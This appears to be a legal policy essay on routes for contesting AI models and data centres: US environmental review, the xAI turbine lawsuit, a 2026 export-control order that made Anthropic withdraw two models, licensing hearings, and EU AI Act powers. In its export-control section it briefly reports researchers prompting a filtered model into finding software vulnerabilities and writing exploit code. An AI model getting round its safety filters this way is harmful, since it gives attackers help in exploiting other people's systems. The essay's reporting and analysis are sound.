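The Supreme Court weakened environmental challenges further in May 2025. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, mainly to carry crude oil. The D.C. Circuit said the Board should have considered the effects of the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Supreme Court disagreed 8–0 because the drilling and refining were separate projects in other places and at other times.

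Justice Kavanaugh, who had written the strict opinion on tyre-pressure warnings as an appeals court judge, wrote for the majority. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains that agencies now get "substantial deference" on what a study covers and how much detail it contains. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, they also don't have to study effects they have no authority to prevent, and a judge who finds a study inadequate doesn't always have to cancel the approval. Under these rules, the court in the frost-bacteria case could probably still have ruled against NIH, because NIH had not considered the main hazard at all. A thin but genuine discussion of the hazard would be much safer from challenge now than in 1985.

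The rules for these studies have changed too. The White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide NEPA regulations shortly before the railway ruling, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review* (2025). It made the repeal final in January 2026, and each agency now relies on its own procedures. The most useful sentence in the old regulations for someone worried about AI was probably the one the D.C. Circuit relied on in 1985, when it said that highly uncertain or unknown risks were a reason to write a full impact statement.

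In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to look for categorical exclusions that would spare large data-centre projects a full environmental review. He also told them to presume that federal funding does not make a project a federal action if it covers less than half the cost.

### Would a federal review of AI models count?

A company can currently release an AI model in the United States without any federal action, so NEPA doesn't apply. In 2023 Congress defined a major federal action as one subject to "substantial Federal control and responsibility", and excluded private projects with little or no federal funding or involvement. A federal grant to the developer might not change this, since the American contribution in the collider case was too small to make the project a major federal action.

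A law requiring developers to get federal permission before releasing a frontier model would give challengers a much better argument. Federal approval was enough to require an environmental study of Berkeley's experiment and Monsanto's alfalfa, even though neither was a government project. NEPA also lists "new and expanding technological advances" among the influences on the environment that worried Congress, so a challenger could argue that releasing a powerful AI model is the sort of decision Congress had in mind.

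The current federal arrangement for early access to models is officially voluntary, and a dispute about genetically modified food suggests that a voluntary review doesn't require an environmental study. In 1992 the FDA announced that it would presume most such foods to be safe, and it encouraged companies to consult it before selling them. Opponents sued, arguing that the FDA should have studied the policy's environmental effects. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), a federal judge in Washington ruled that the policy was not a major federal action because it did not change what companies could lawfully do. Opponents of an AI model would have to show that the government's review was voluntary only in name.

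Even a compulsory review might leave out most of what worries people. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of restarting a reactor there. The Supreme Court unanimously held that NEPA did not require this, because it covers only effects caused by a change in the physical environment, and fear of an accident is not one of them. By that reasoning, an agency reviewing an AI model could ignore fraud and job losses. The risk that a model might help someone release a pathogen would be harder to ignore, although the agency could argue that the criminal's choice breaks the causal link. The model's use of electricity and water is a physical effect, but after the railway case the agency could treat the data centres as separate projects.

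A compulsory federal licence would probably be a major federal action under NEPA, unless Congress exempted it. The resulting study would be narrow, but the delay might matter more than the content. The 2023 amendments generally allow an agency two years to finish an impact statement and one year for an assessment. An AI model might be obsolete after a two-year delay, whereas alfalfa would still be worth selling. A NEPA suit would therefore be unusually powerful against AI developers, and the agency would have a strong reason to write a categorical exclusion for AI licences at the outset.

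### The gas turbines near Memphis

Environmental law applies much more clearly to the data centres where developers train and run their models. The most important current case concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. It built a gas-fired power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply its Colossus 2 data centre, about a mile away across the Tennessee border.

The Clean Air Act requires companies to get a permit before they build a major source of air pollution. If a company doesn't, and regulators do nothing, the Act lets other people sue after giving 60 days' notice. The civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice in February 2026 and sued in April. Its account of the facts is in the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026):

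- **July 2025:** Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in a two-paragraph letter that its turbines were exempt from permits. They sat on trailers, which made them "mobile", and they would stay for less than 12 months.
- **December 2025:** The plant had 27 turbines, up from 18 in August.
- **March 2026:** The state gave xAI's subsidiary a permit for a different, cleaner set of turbines.
- **April 2026:** Aerial photographs showed 33 turbines, none of which had a permit.

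The NAACP calculated that those 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743 tons in the most recent year on record. By October, the NAACP's lawyers estimated that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons.

The NAACP named members who live, work and go to church nearby, some less than a mile from the smokestacks, so its standing does not depend on multiplying a tiny probability of harm by a huge membership. It also used the company's own modelling, which showed that pollution from the turbines with a permit would exceed the level regulators treat as significant up to 20 kilometres away. Those turbines would emit only about a sixth as much as the 33 on site in April.

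In June the Justice Department tried to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the plant was needed to power a critical AI data centre (Altoona Mirror, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution suit against xAI*, 2026). A lawyer for the NAACP called this a "desperate attempt" to protect rich technology companies (ABC News, *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*). The head of the Environmental Protection Agency later backed the motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, 2026).

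The court let the government join the case in October but held that it could not end a citizen suit on its own, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Judge Debra Brown then rejected xAI's request for dismissal, ruling that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan and that citizen suits do not violate the Constitution (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026, quoting her opinion from a CNBC report). She also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue under the Act (Ireland, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether xAI had broken the law, and neither required it to switch anything off.

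The plaintiffs could still lose on appeal. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, has closely examined standing and remedies in recent environmental citizen suits. The firm sees the case as a contest over who has the final say when state and federal regulators both decline to require a permit. If the government won that argument, a federal administration that favoured a particular AI company could protect it from lawsuits by its neighbours as well as from regulators.

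The NAACP and its lawyers have also filed an administrative appeal against the air permit for xAI's first data centre, in Memphis itself, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online guide to the documents. The local health department issued the permit in July 2025, when the company had already been running turbines there without one.

### State reviews and local votes

State and local governments have more power over data centres than federal agencies do, because developers usually need state or local permission to build. California, New York and several other states have their own versions of NEPA, which apply to state and local permits. California's is stronger than NEPA, because an agency generally has to adopt feasible measures to reduce serious harm as well as describe it. But no state requires a permit to release an AI model, so these laws, like NEPA, don't cover the release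 itself.

Residents often win challenges to data centres under ordinary planning law. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centres next to the Manassas battlefield. A homeowners' association and other residents had sued, and the judge found that the county had not properly advertised its public hearing. That month, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a secretive project near the city's drinking-water wells.

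In American environmental politics, a local moratorium is the closest equivalent to the pause that AI protesters have demanded. Residents can ask for one without legal standing or expert evidence, and it needs only a majority of the council to pass. But a council's power ends at the city limits. When Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex land for a data-centre complex called Project Blue, also in August 2025, the developer redesigned the cooling system and continued with the site outside the city.

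### Why stopping a building seldom stops a model

If a judge shuts down a power plant, the developer can still run its model anywhere it has suitable chips. The largest developers use many sites and rent capacity from cloud companies. A developer that loses one data center may have to pay more or serve customers more slowly, but it has no legal duty to withdraw the model.

People who sue over data centres also tend to seek remedies that a developer can provide. The NAACP (2026) asked the court to make xAI stop running the gas plant until it has the required permits, install pollution controls and pay penalties. xAI could do all of that and still offer its Grok models. This would help people in Southaven with asthma, but it would not address concerns that Grok itself is dangerous.

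xAI and the government have suggested that more is at stake. xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the military relies on Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny, when it was trying to pause the case. Companies and governments have an obvious reason to exaggerate when they want a judge to leave a power plant alone. But they may be partly right about future models, since a developer short of electricity might have to train its next model later or make it smaller.

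If enough towns refused data centres, they could slow the whole industry, which no single lawsuit against a model is likely to do. But this would hold back careful and careless developers alike, and it would favour whichever company had already built the most.

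## Licences, hearings and government orders to withdraw a model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were then three days old. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone in a single evening, and they did not return until July 1. No lawsuit or petition has had this effect.

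Officials imposed and lifted that order in private. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, must hold a hearing when people affected by a licence ask for one and raise a serious objection. Viewers can also ask the government not to renew a television station's licence.

### How the government forced the withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong filters against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer filters, to a small group of partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis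 by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that a US company took concerns about a bypass to senior officials.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. It was an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. The Miami Herald reported that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance.

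Commerce cited two legal grounds. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but the company worked out that it was the bypass. Anthropic later found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. These were Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious reason to play down the problem. If the results were right, though, the order cut off access to capabilities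 that other models still offered. Commerce acted against one company anyway, as Califano did with phenformin.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown about seven hours after the letter arrived. Open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and new ones ran on the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8, according to 9to5Mac. Products built on Fable 5 also got errors until their developers switched them to another model. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). This description seems a bit strong for the loss of a tool that had been on sale for three days, but a small firm in a fast-moving market could plausibly fall behind competitors in two and a half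 weeks.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5. On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). He confirmed the change on X, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

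By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses, and computing power for joint research. The withdrawal ended much as Tesla's Autopilot recall did, with the product back in use and a stricter safeguard added, so people who think such a model should not exist got only an 18-day pause.

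### Is using a model an export?

Commerce may not have had the power to issue the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown points out that Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests it may not already have that power.

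Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the export rules, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to their country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The rules on releases inside the United States also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

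The government's best reply is probably that rivals can distill a model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay counters that distillation is like reconstructing a program from its object code, which is possible but laborious, and that the rules don't treat that possibility as a release. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggests instead that particular answers could be controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That theory seems more promising for a future order, but this one covered the models as a whole and named no such items.

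The military-intelligence regulation was also an awkward basis for a worldwide ban, because it concerns only a short list of countries. A Canadian programmer at Legion, for example, posed no obvious Chinese or Russian intelligence risk.

The government's power under the export rules wouldn't reach every frontier model. The rules generally exclude software that the publisher has made freely available, so they would be much harder to use against open-weight models.

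### Who could contest the order

Congress has largely kept courts out of export control. Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, actions taken under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public comment, formal hearings and judicial review. A challenger therefore can't use the ordinary argument that the Commerce Department acted arbitrarily or ignored the evidence.

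The two remaining arguments are that the order violates the Constitution and that it goes beyond what Congress authorised. The second is very hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker sued after Commerce restricted exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit said the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and it couldn't. Showing that Commerce arguably misread the word "release" might not be enough.

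Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a category that another statute protects from similar controls. Legion's standing looked fairly good because it had lost a tool it was using and could point to the order as the cause. But it dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal question is still open, and a government could keep it open by lifting its orders after a few weeks.

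Anthropic had more options than its customers. It could apply for a licence or appeal within the Commerce Department to the head of the export-control bureau, though he would have been reviewing a letter signed by his own boss. The company instead complied, objected publicly and negotiated.

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what evidence the department had, whether rival models could do the same things, and who would decide when access could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

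People who want a model withdrawn have even fewer legal options than Legion. Because of the exemption in section 4821, they can't rely on the general right to petition an agency for a rule, and Commerce doesn't have to answer them. They can still write to the department, and Amazon's research evidently got its attention. But Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, employs people who can test them, and can get a meeting with officials. A nonprofit with the same evidence might have waited much longer for a response.

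### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an order on early government access to powerful models. Officials had argued over whether to make the scheme compulsory. The White House adviser David Sacks secured a voluntary scheme with a 30-day testing window, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

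The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide, using classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The tests assess hacking ability, so a model unusually good at helping people make pathogens could fall outside the scheme. The order also says that it gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government.

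On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it didn't think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

Officials then had to write the framework for future releases. They reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In November they were still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) says this leaves it unclear which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether companies may share models with foreign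 governments.

Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system, and makes the case at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the left-leaning think tank where he works. He argues that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models will not feel free to refuse a request. He also worries that the government could show favouritism by letting one company release a model while holding back its rival, or by giving one political party early access. Some of the same criticism has come from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the June order was really setting up involuntary pre-approval, and that events proved this within weeks.

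Sacks, by contrast, said that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, as quoted by the conservative site NewsBusters in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took the order as evidence that the administration had little appetite for regulating AI. A separate Just Security article adds that no president could impose a licence without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop one who tried.

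Sacks overstates the text. The relevant clause provides that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. It doesn't ban licensing under other laws, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Commerce used one of those powers ten days later. The legal point in Just Security is sounder, because Congress has passed no such statute. But the prediction about courts hasn't come true so far. The only customer suit ended without a ruling, and OpenAI had no order to sue over.

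The process seems to be licensing in practice for the biggest American developers, but it lacks most of what makes a licensing system useful to outsiders, including a public application to oppose and a published standard to cite. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called it "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The testing agreements that the government made with Anthropic and OpenAI before the Trump order did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

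The White House added the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump, on September 29, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Auditors may well catch problems a company has missed, and a published audit would be useful evidence for a challenger. But members of the public can't enforce commitments made to the president. If a company falsely told customers that it had kept its commitments, the FTC might be able to treat that as deception.

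### Hearings on nuclear licences

The Atomic Energy Act gives outsiders a formal part in licensing. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers granting, suspending, revoking or amending a reactor licence, it must hold a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected", and must admit that person as a party. These parties, which the NRC calls interveners, can obtain documents, submit evidence and appeal.

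The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor has enough at stake to challenge its licence. Those residents don't have to calculate their chance of dying in an accident, and Public Citizen's tyre case failed at that step.

Getting an objection accepted is much harder. An intervener must submit at least one specific "contention", support it with facts or expert opinion, and show a genuine dispute with the application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened these requirements in 1989, and the D.C. Circuit upheld them the next year. A general fear of nuclear power doesn't qualify as a contention, and neither does a challenge to the NRC's own rules.

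Interveners who clear these hurdles seldom stop a plant, but it has happened. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused the Byron plant in Illinois an operating licence because it had no confidence in the quality of the construction work. An appeal board ordered more hearings, and Byron then got its licence. In 1997 a board refused a licence for a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, partly because the NRC's staff had not properly considered whether the choice of site was racially biased. The commissioners overturned part of that decision the next year, but the company abandoned the project. In 2012 interveners defeated a planned reactor at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, because a French company owned the whole project and the Act bars foreign control.

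Admission also determines who can go to court afterwards. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), Texas and a local landowner sued over a licence to store nuclear waste in the state. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against them because neither had become a party to the NRC's proceeding. Texas had only sent in comments. Legion would have needed to claim that an agency had exceeded its powers, a type of claim the majority called "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

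Opponents lose most of this leverage once a plant is running. Anyone can petition the NRC to suspend or revoke a licence, but the agency's inspector general found in 2017 that none of the 38 petitions filed over the previous four financial years had led to an order. Courts have generally declined to review the NRC's refusals, relying on *Heckler v. Chaney*. In May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to speed up licensing and streamline its hearings.

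### Viewers against a television station

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used to hear objections to a station's licence only from competitors who stood to lose money or from other stations suffering electrical interference, on the theory that the FCC itself looked after the viewers.

The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, tested that theory in Jackson, Mississippi. The television station WLBT had a record of hostility to the civil rights movement and of cutting off network programmes about it. Almost half the people in its main service area were Black. In 1964 the church recorded and analysed a week of the station's output, then joined with two Black civil rights leaders from the state to ask the FCC not to renew WLBT's licence.

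The FCC said they had no standing because their interest was no different from that of any other viewer. Because of their complaints, it renewed the licence for one year instead of three, but it refused to hold a hearing.

In *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Warren Burger, later Chief Justice, wrote that the idea that the FCC can always represent viewers effectively was "one of those assumptions we collectively try to work with" until experience shows otherwise. The FCC did not have to admit every viewer, but it had to admit responsible representatives of the public, such as churches, unions and civic groups. It could choose among them to keep the hearing manageable.

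Viewers had won the right in court to take part in the hearing, but the examiner put the burden of proof on the church instead of the station, and in 1968 the FCC renewed the licence for three years. In 1969 the court found the record beyond repair and itself cancelled the renewal. A nonprofit group took over the station in 1971, seven years after the original petition.

Any "party in interest" can now file a petition to deny a broadcast licence. The petition must allege specific facts, supported by a sworn statement, and the FCC must hold a hearing if those facts raise a substantial question. The FCC very rarely denies renewal, particularly since Congress made renewal easier in 1996. A petition can have more effect when a sale is awaiting approval. In 2023 the FCC sent the $5.4 billion sale of the broadcaster Tegna to a hearing after unions and public-interest groups, including the church's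 media arm, objected. The buyer's financing would have run out before a hearing finished, and the sale collapsed within three months.

### What a frontier licence with hearings would require

Congress would first have to require a licence, because the NRC and the FCC both decide on applications that outsiders know about. The agency would publish a notice of each application, the tests it relies on and the standard for approval. Classified tests of hacking ability wouldn't rule this out. The NRC shows sensitive security information to cleared lawyers and experts under a protective order, although small groups may struggle to find them.

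A rule about who can take part would need a different test from the 50-mile radius, because distance from a dangerous model doesn't determine who is at risk. The approach in the church's case, admitting a few serious organisations that can speak for people at risk, looks easier to adapt. The constitutional limits on federal courts don't apply to agencies, so Congress could admit groups that would never have standing to sue. Those groups would still need standing to appeal to a federal court, so a safety nonprofit with no injured members might be unable to challenge the agency's decision there.

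Interveners would also need money for experts and access to evidence, including the developer's safety tests and perhaps the model itself. Congress has barred the NRC from paying interveners' costs since the early 1990s, whereas California's utility regulator makes utilities compensate groups that contribute substantially to a decision.

The biggest difficulty with hearings is delay. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as they stood in 2025, opponents typically had 60 days to request a hearing, the applicant had 25 days to answer and the opponents had another 7 to reply. The board then aimed to rule within 45 days on whether to accept the objection. That adds up to 137 days before anybody hears evidence, and competitors as well as safety groups would be tempted to object in order to cause that delay. However, since 1983 the commission has been able to let a licence amendment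 take effect before the hearing if it involves no significant hazard, and an AI regulator could treat routine model updates the same way.

Long delays could also raise First Amendment problems. Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go promptly to court and bear the burden of proof. Applying these requirements to AI licensing would make it hard to put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does, at least for published weights.

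A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by treating hosted and open models differently. A hosted model could go on sale provisionally while the hearing continues, because its developer can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did when it switched Fable 5 off in an evening. Developers of open models would have to wait until the hearing was over to publish the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

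## Complaints, alerts and market withdrawal under the EU AI Act

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a specific power to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, arguably had to stretch its export rules to take Fable 5 offline.

The AI Act gives the general public no formal way to ask the Commission to use that power. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer, and a panel of scientists can send the Commission an alert. Everyone else has to complain about something narrower or persuade one of those groups to act.

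### What the Commission can demand

The power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text as amended in July 2026. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to do any of three things:

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU
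- restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The only condition for withdrawal is that it must be necessary and appropriate. On the plain wording, the Commission could request it without finding a breach or finishing an evaluation. But a request based on weak evidence would be vulnerable in court, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

"Request" makes the power sound weaker than it is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, lists ignoring such a request among four grounds for a fine. The other three are breaking the Act's rules, answering an information request badly, and refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company,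 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The duties are modest for most models. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

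Developers outside Europe have the same duties if they offer the model in the EU. But a withdrawal would cover only the EU market, so an American developer could block European users and keep selling the model elsewhere. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The steps before a withdrawal

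The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has several milder tools to try first:

1. **Technical dialogue.** Staff talk to the developer informally. The AI Office calls this its "first tool of choice" in the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and expects to use formal powers when talking isn't enough.
2. **Information request (Article 91).** The developer must hand over documents and answer questions.
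3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the information is insufficient, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, its staff or independent experts can test the model themselves.
4. **Structured dialogue.** Before requesting measures, the AI Office may discuss them with the developer, who can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and declare the matter closed.
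5. **Measures (Article 93).** These run from compliance to recall.
6. **Fines (Article 101).**

The AI Office does not have to go through every step. Article 94 protects the developer by applying safeguards from the EU's product-safety rules, under which a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against its product.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for the European Commission's evaluations of general-purpose AI models. Under it, the Commission can ask for a model's source code and weights, and for the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the Commission is testing.

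The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when it has found an apparent breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can do this only before it opens formal proceedings. In April, Uuk (2026), who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, called that limit arbitrary in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, since investigations may take a long time. Uuk also wanted the text to confirm that the power covers models already on sale. The Commission kept the limit and didn't add the confirmation, though the omission may not matter because the Act defines "making available" as any supply of a model on the EU market, not only the first.

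A developer could also challenge interim orders by arguing that procedural rules can't create a power that lawmakers left out of the Act. Article 93 refers to requests, and the power to order a model off the market appears only in a procedural regulation that the Commission wrote for itself.

Commitments from the developer are probably the most likely outcome of a serious case. Tesla kept Autopilot on the road by adding warnings, and Anthropic got Fable 5 back into use by adding a filter. A European developer facing a withdrawal request would have good reason to offer something similar. In EU competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of proposed commitments and invite outside comments before accepting them. The AI Act does not require this, so someone who wanted the model withdrawn might not hear of a deal until after the Commission had made it.

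### Who can reach the AI Office

| Route | Who can use it | What it can be about | What they get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| General complaint (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | An AI system, but not the developer's duties for the underlying model | A reference number, and notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build an AI system on the model | The model developer's duties | The same, plus a hearing before the Commission closes any proceedings the complaint led to |
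| Whistleblower tool | People who work with the developer | Violations by the developer | An anonymous inbox with progress updates |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel | The risk from a model | A decision within two weeks |

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products on sale. Complainants don't appear to need a specific interest or proof of damage, according to *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. A person who has never used a chatbot can therefore complain about one, whereas a US federal court would dismiss their case.

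The authority has few duties to the complainant. It must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, according to the Act's text on the legal reference site Springlex. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a right to go to court against the national AI authority, like the one Europeans have against privacy regulators, but the final Act doesn't include it.

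Article 88 is the bigger problem for a system-level challenge because it gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. A national authority can't act on a model it receives a complaint about.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as credit-scoring tools, until December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products until August 2028. It did not delay the Commission's powers over models.

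The Digital Omnibus changed where some complaints go. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a model from the same company, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so a complaint about it generally goes to the AI Office instead of a national regulator.

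The AI Office accepts these complaints from individuals and organisations through an online form, but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for models. The office enforces the rules for both a chatbot and the model underneath it, but takes complaints from the public only about the chatbot.

### A user, a non-user and a campaign group

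A ChatGPT user in Spain could complain that ChatGPT failed to tell people they were talking to a machine, or that it manipulated vulnerable users in ways the Act bans, because those rules apply to AI systems. If she complained that OpenAI hadn't properly assessed whether its newest model could help somebody make a biological weapon, she would be alleging a breach of Article 55, which applies to models, and the complaint form isn't meant for that.

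Even a complaint that fits the form has to name the country where "the incident" happened, which is much easier for someone a chatbot has deceived than for someone worried about an attack that hasn't taken place. If the complaint succeeded, the AI Office might in theory take ChatGPT off the EU market, but other products could keep using the same model.

Under the EU AI Act, people who have never used ChatGPT have the same rights to complain about it as its users. Victims of an AI agent have the same rights to complain about that agent. Being hacked by someone else's model doesn't make a company a downstream provider, so it can't use the channel for complaints about model providers' duties unless it also builds on that model. It could write to the AI Office or go to the police, but the Act gives it no special status.

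The Future of Life Institute has suggested a way round the gap. Article 85 doesn't limit complaints to breaches by AI systems, so a person could arguably complain about a model to the authority in their own country. Under Article 88, that authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over models where necessary for the authority's own work. The Omnibus has since narrowed this route. National authorities no longer supervise the leading developers' own chatbots, so they would need to be investigating something else, such as a bank's credit tool built on another company's model. The postponement of the high-risk rules also leaves them less to investigate.

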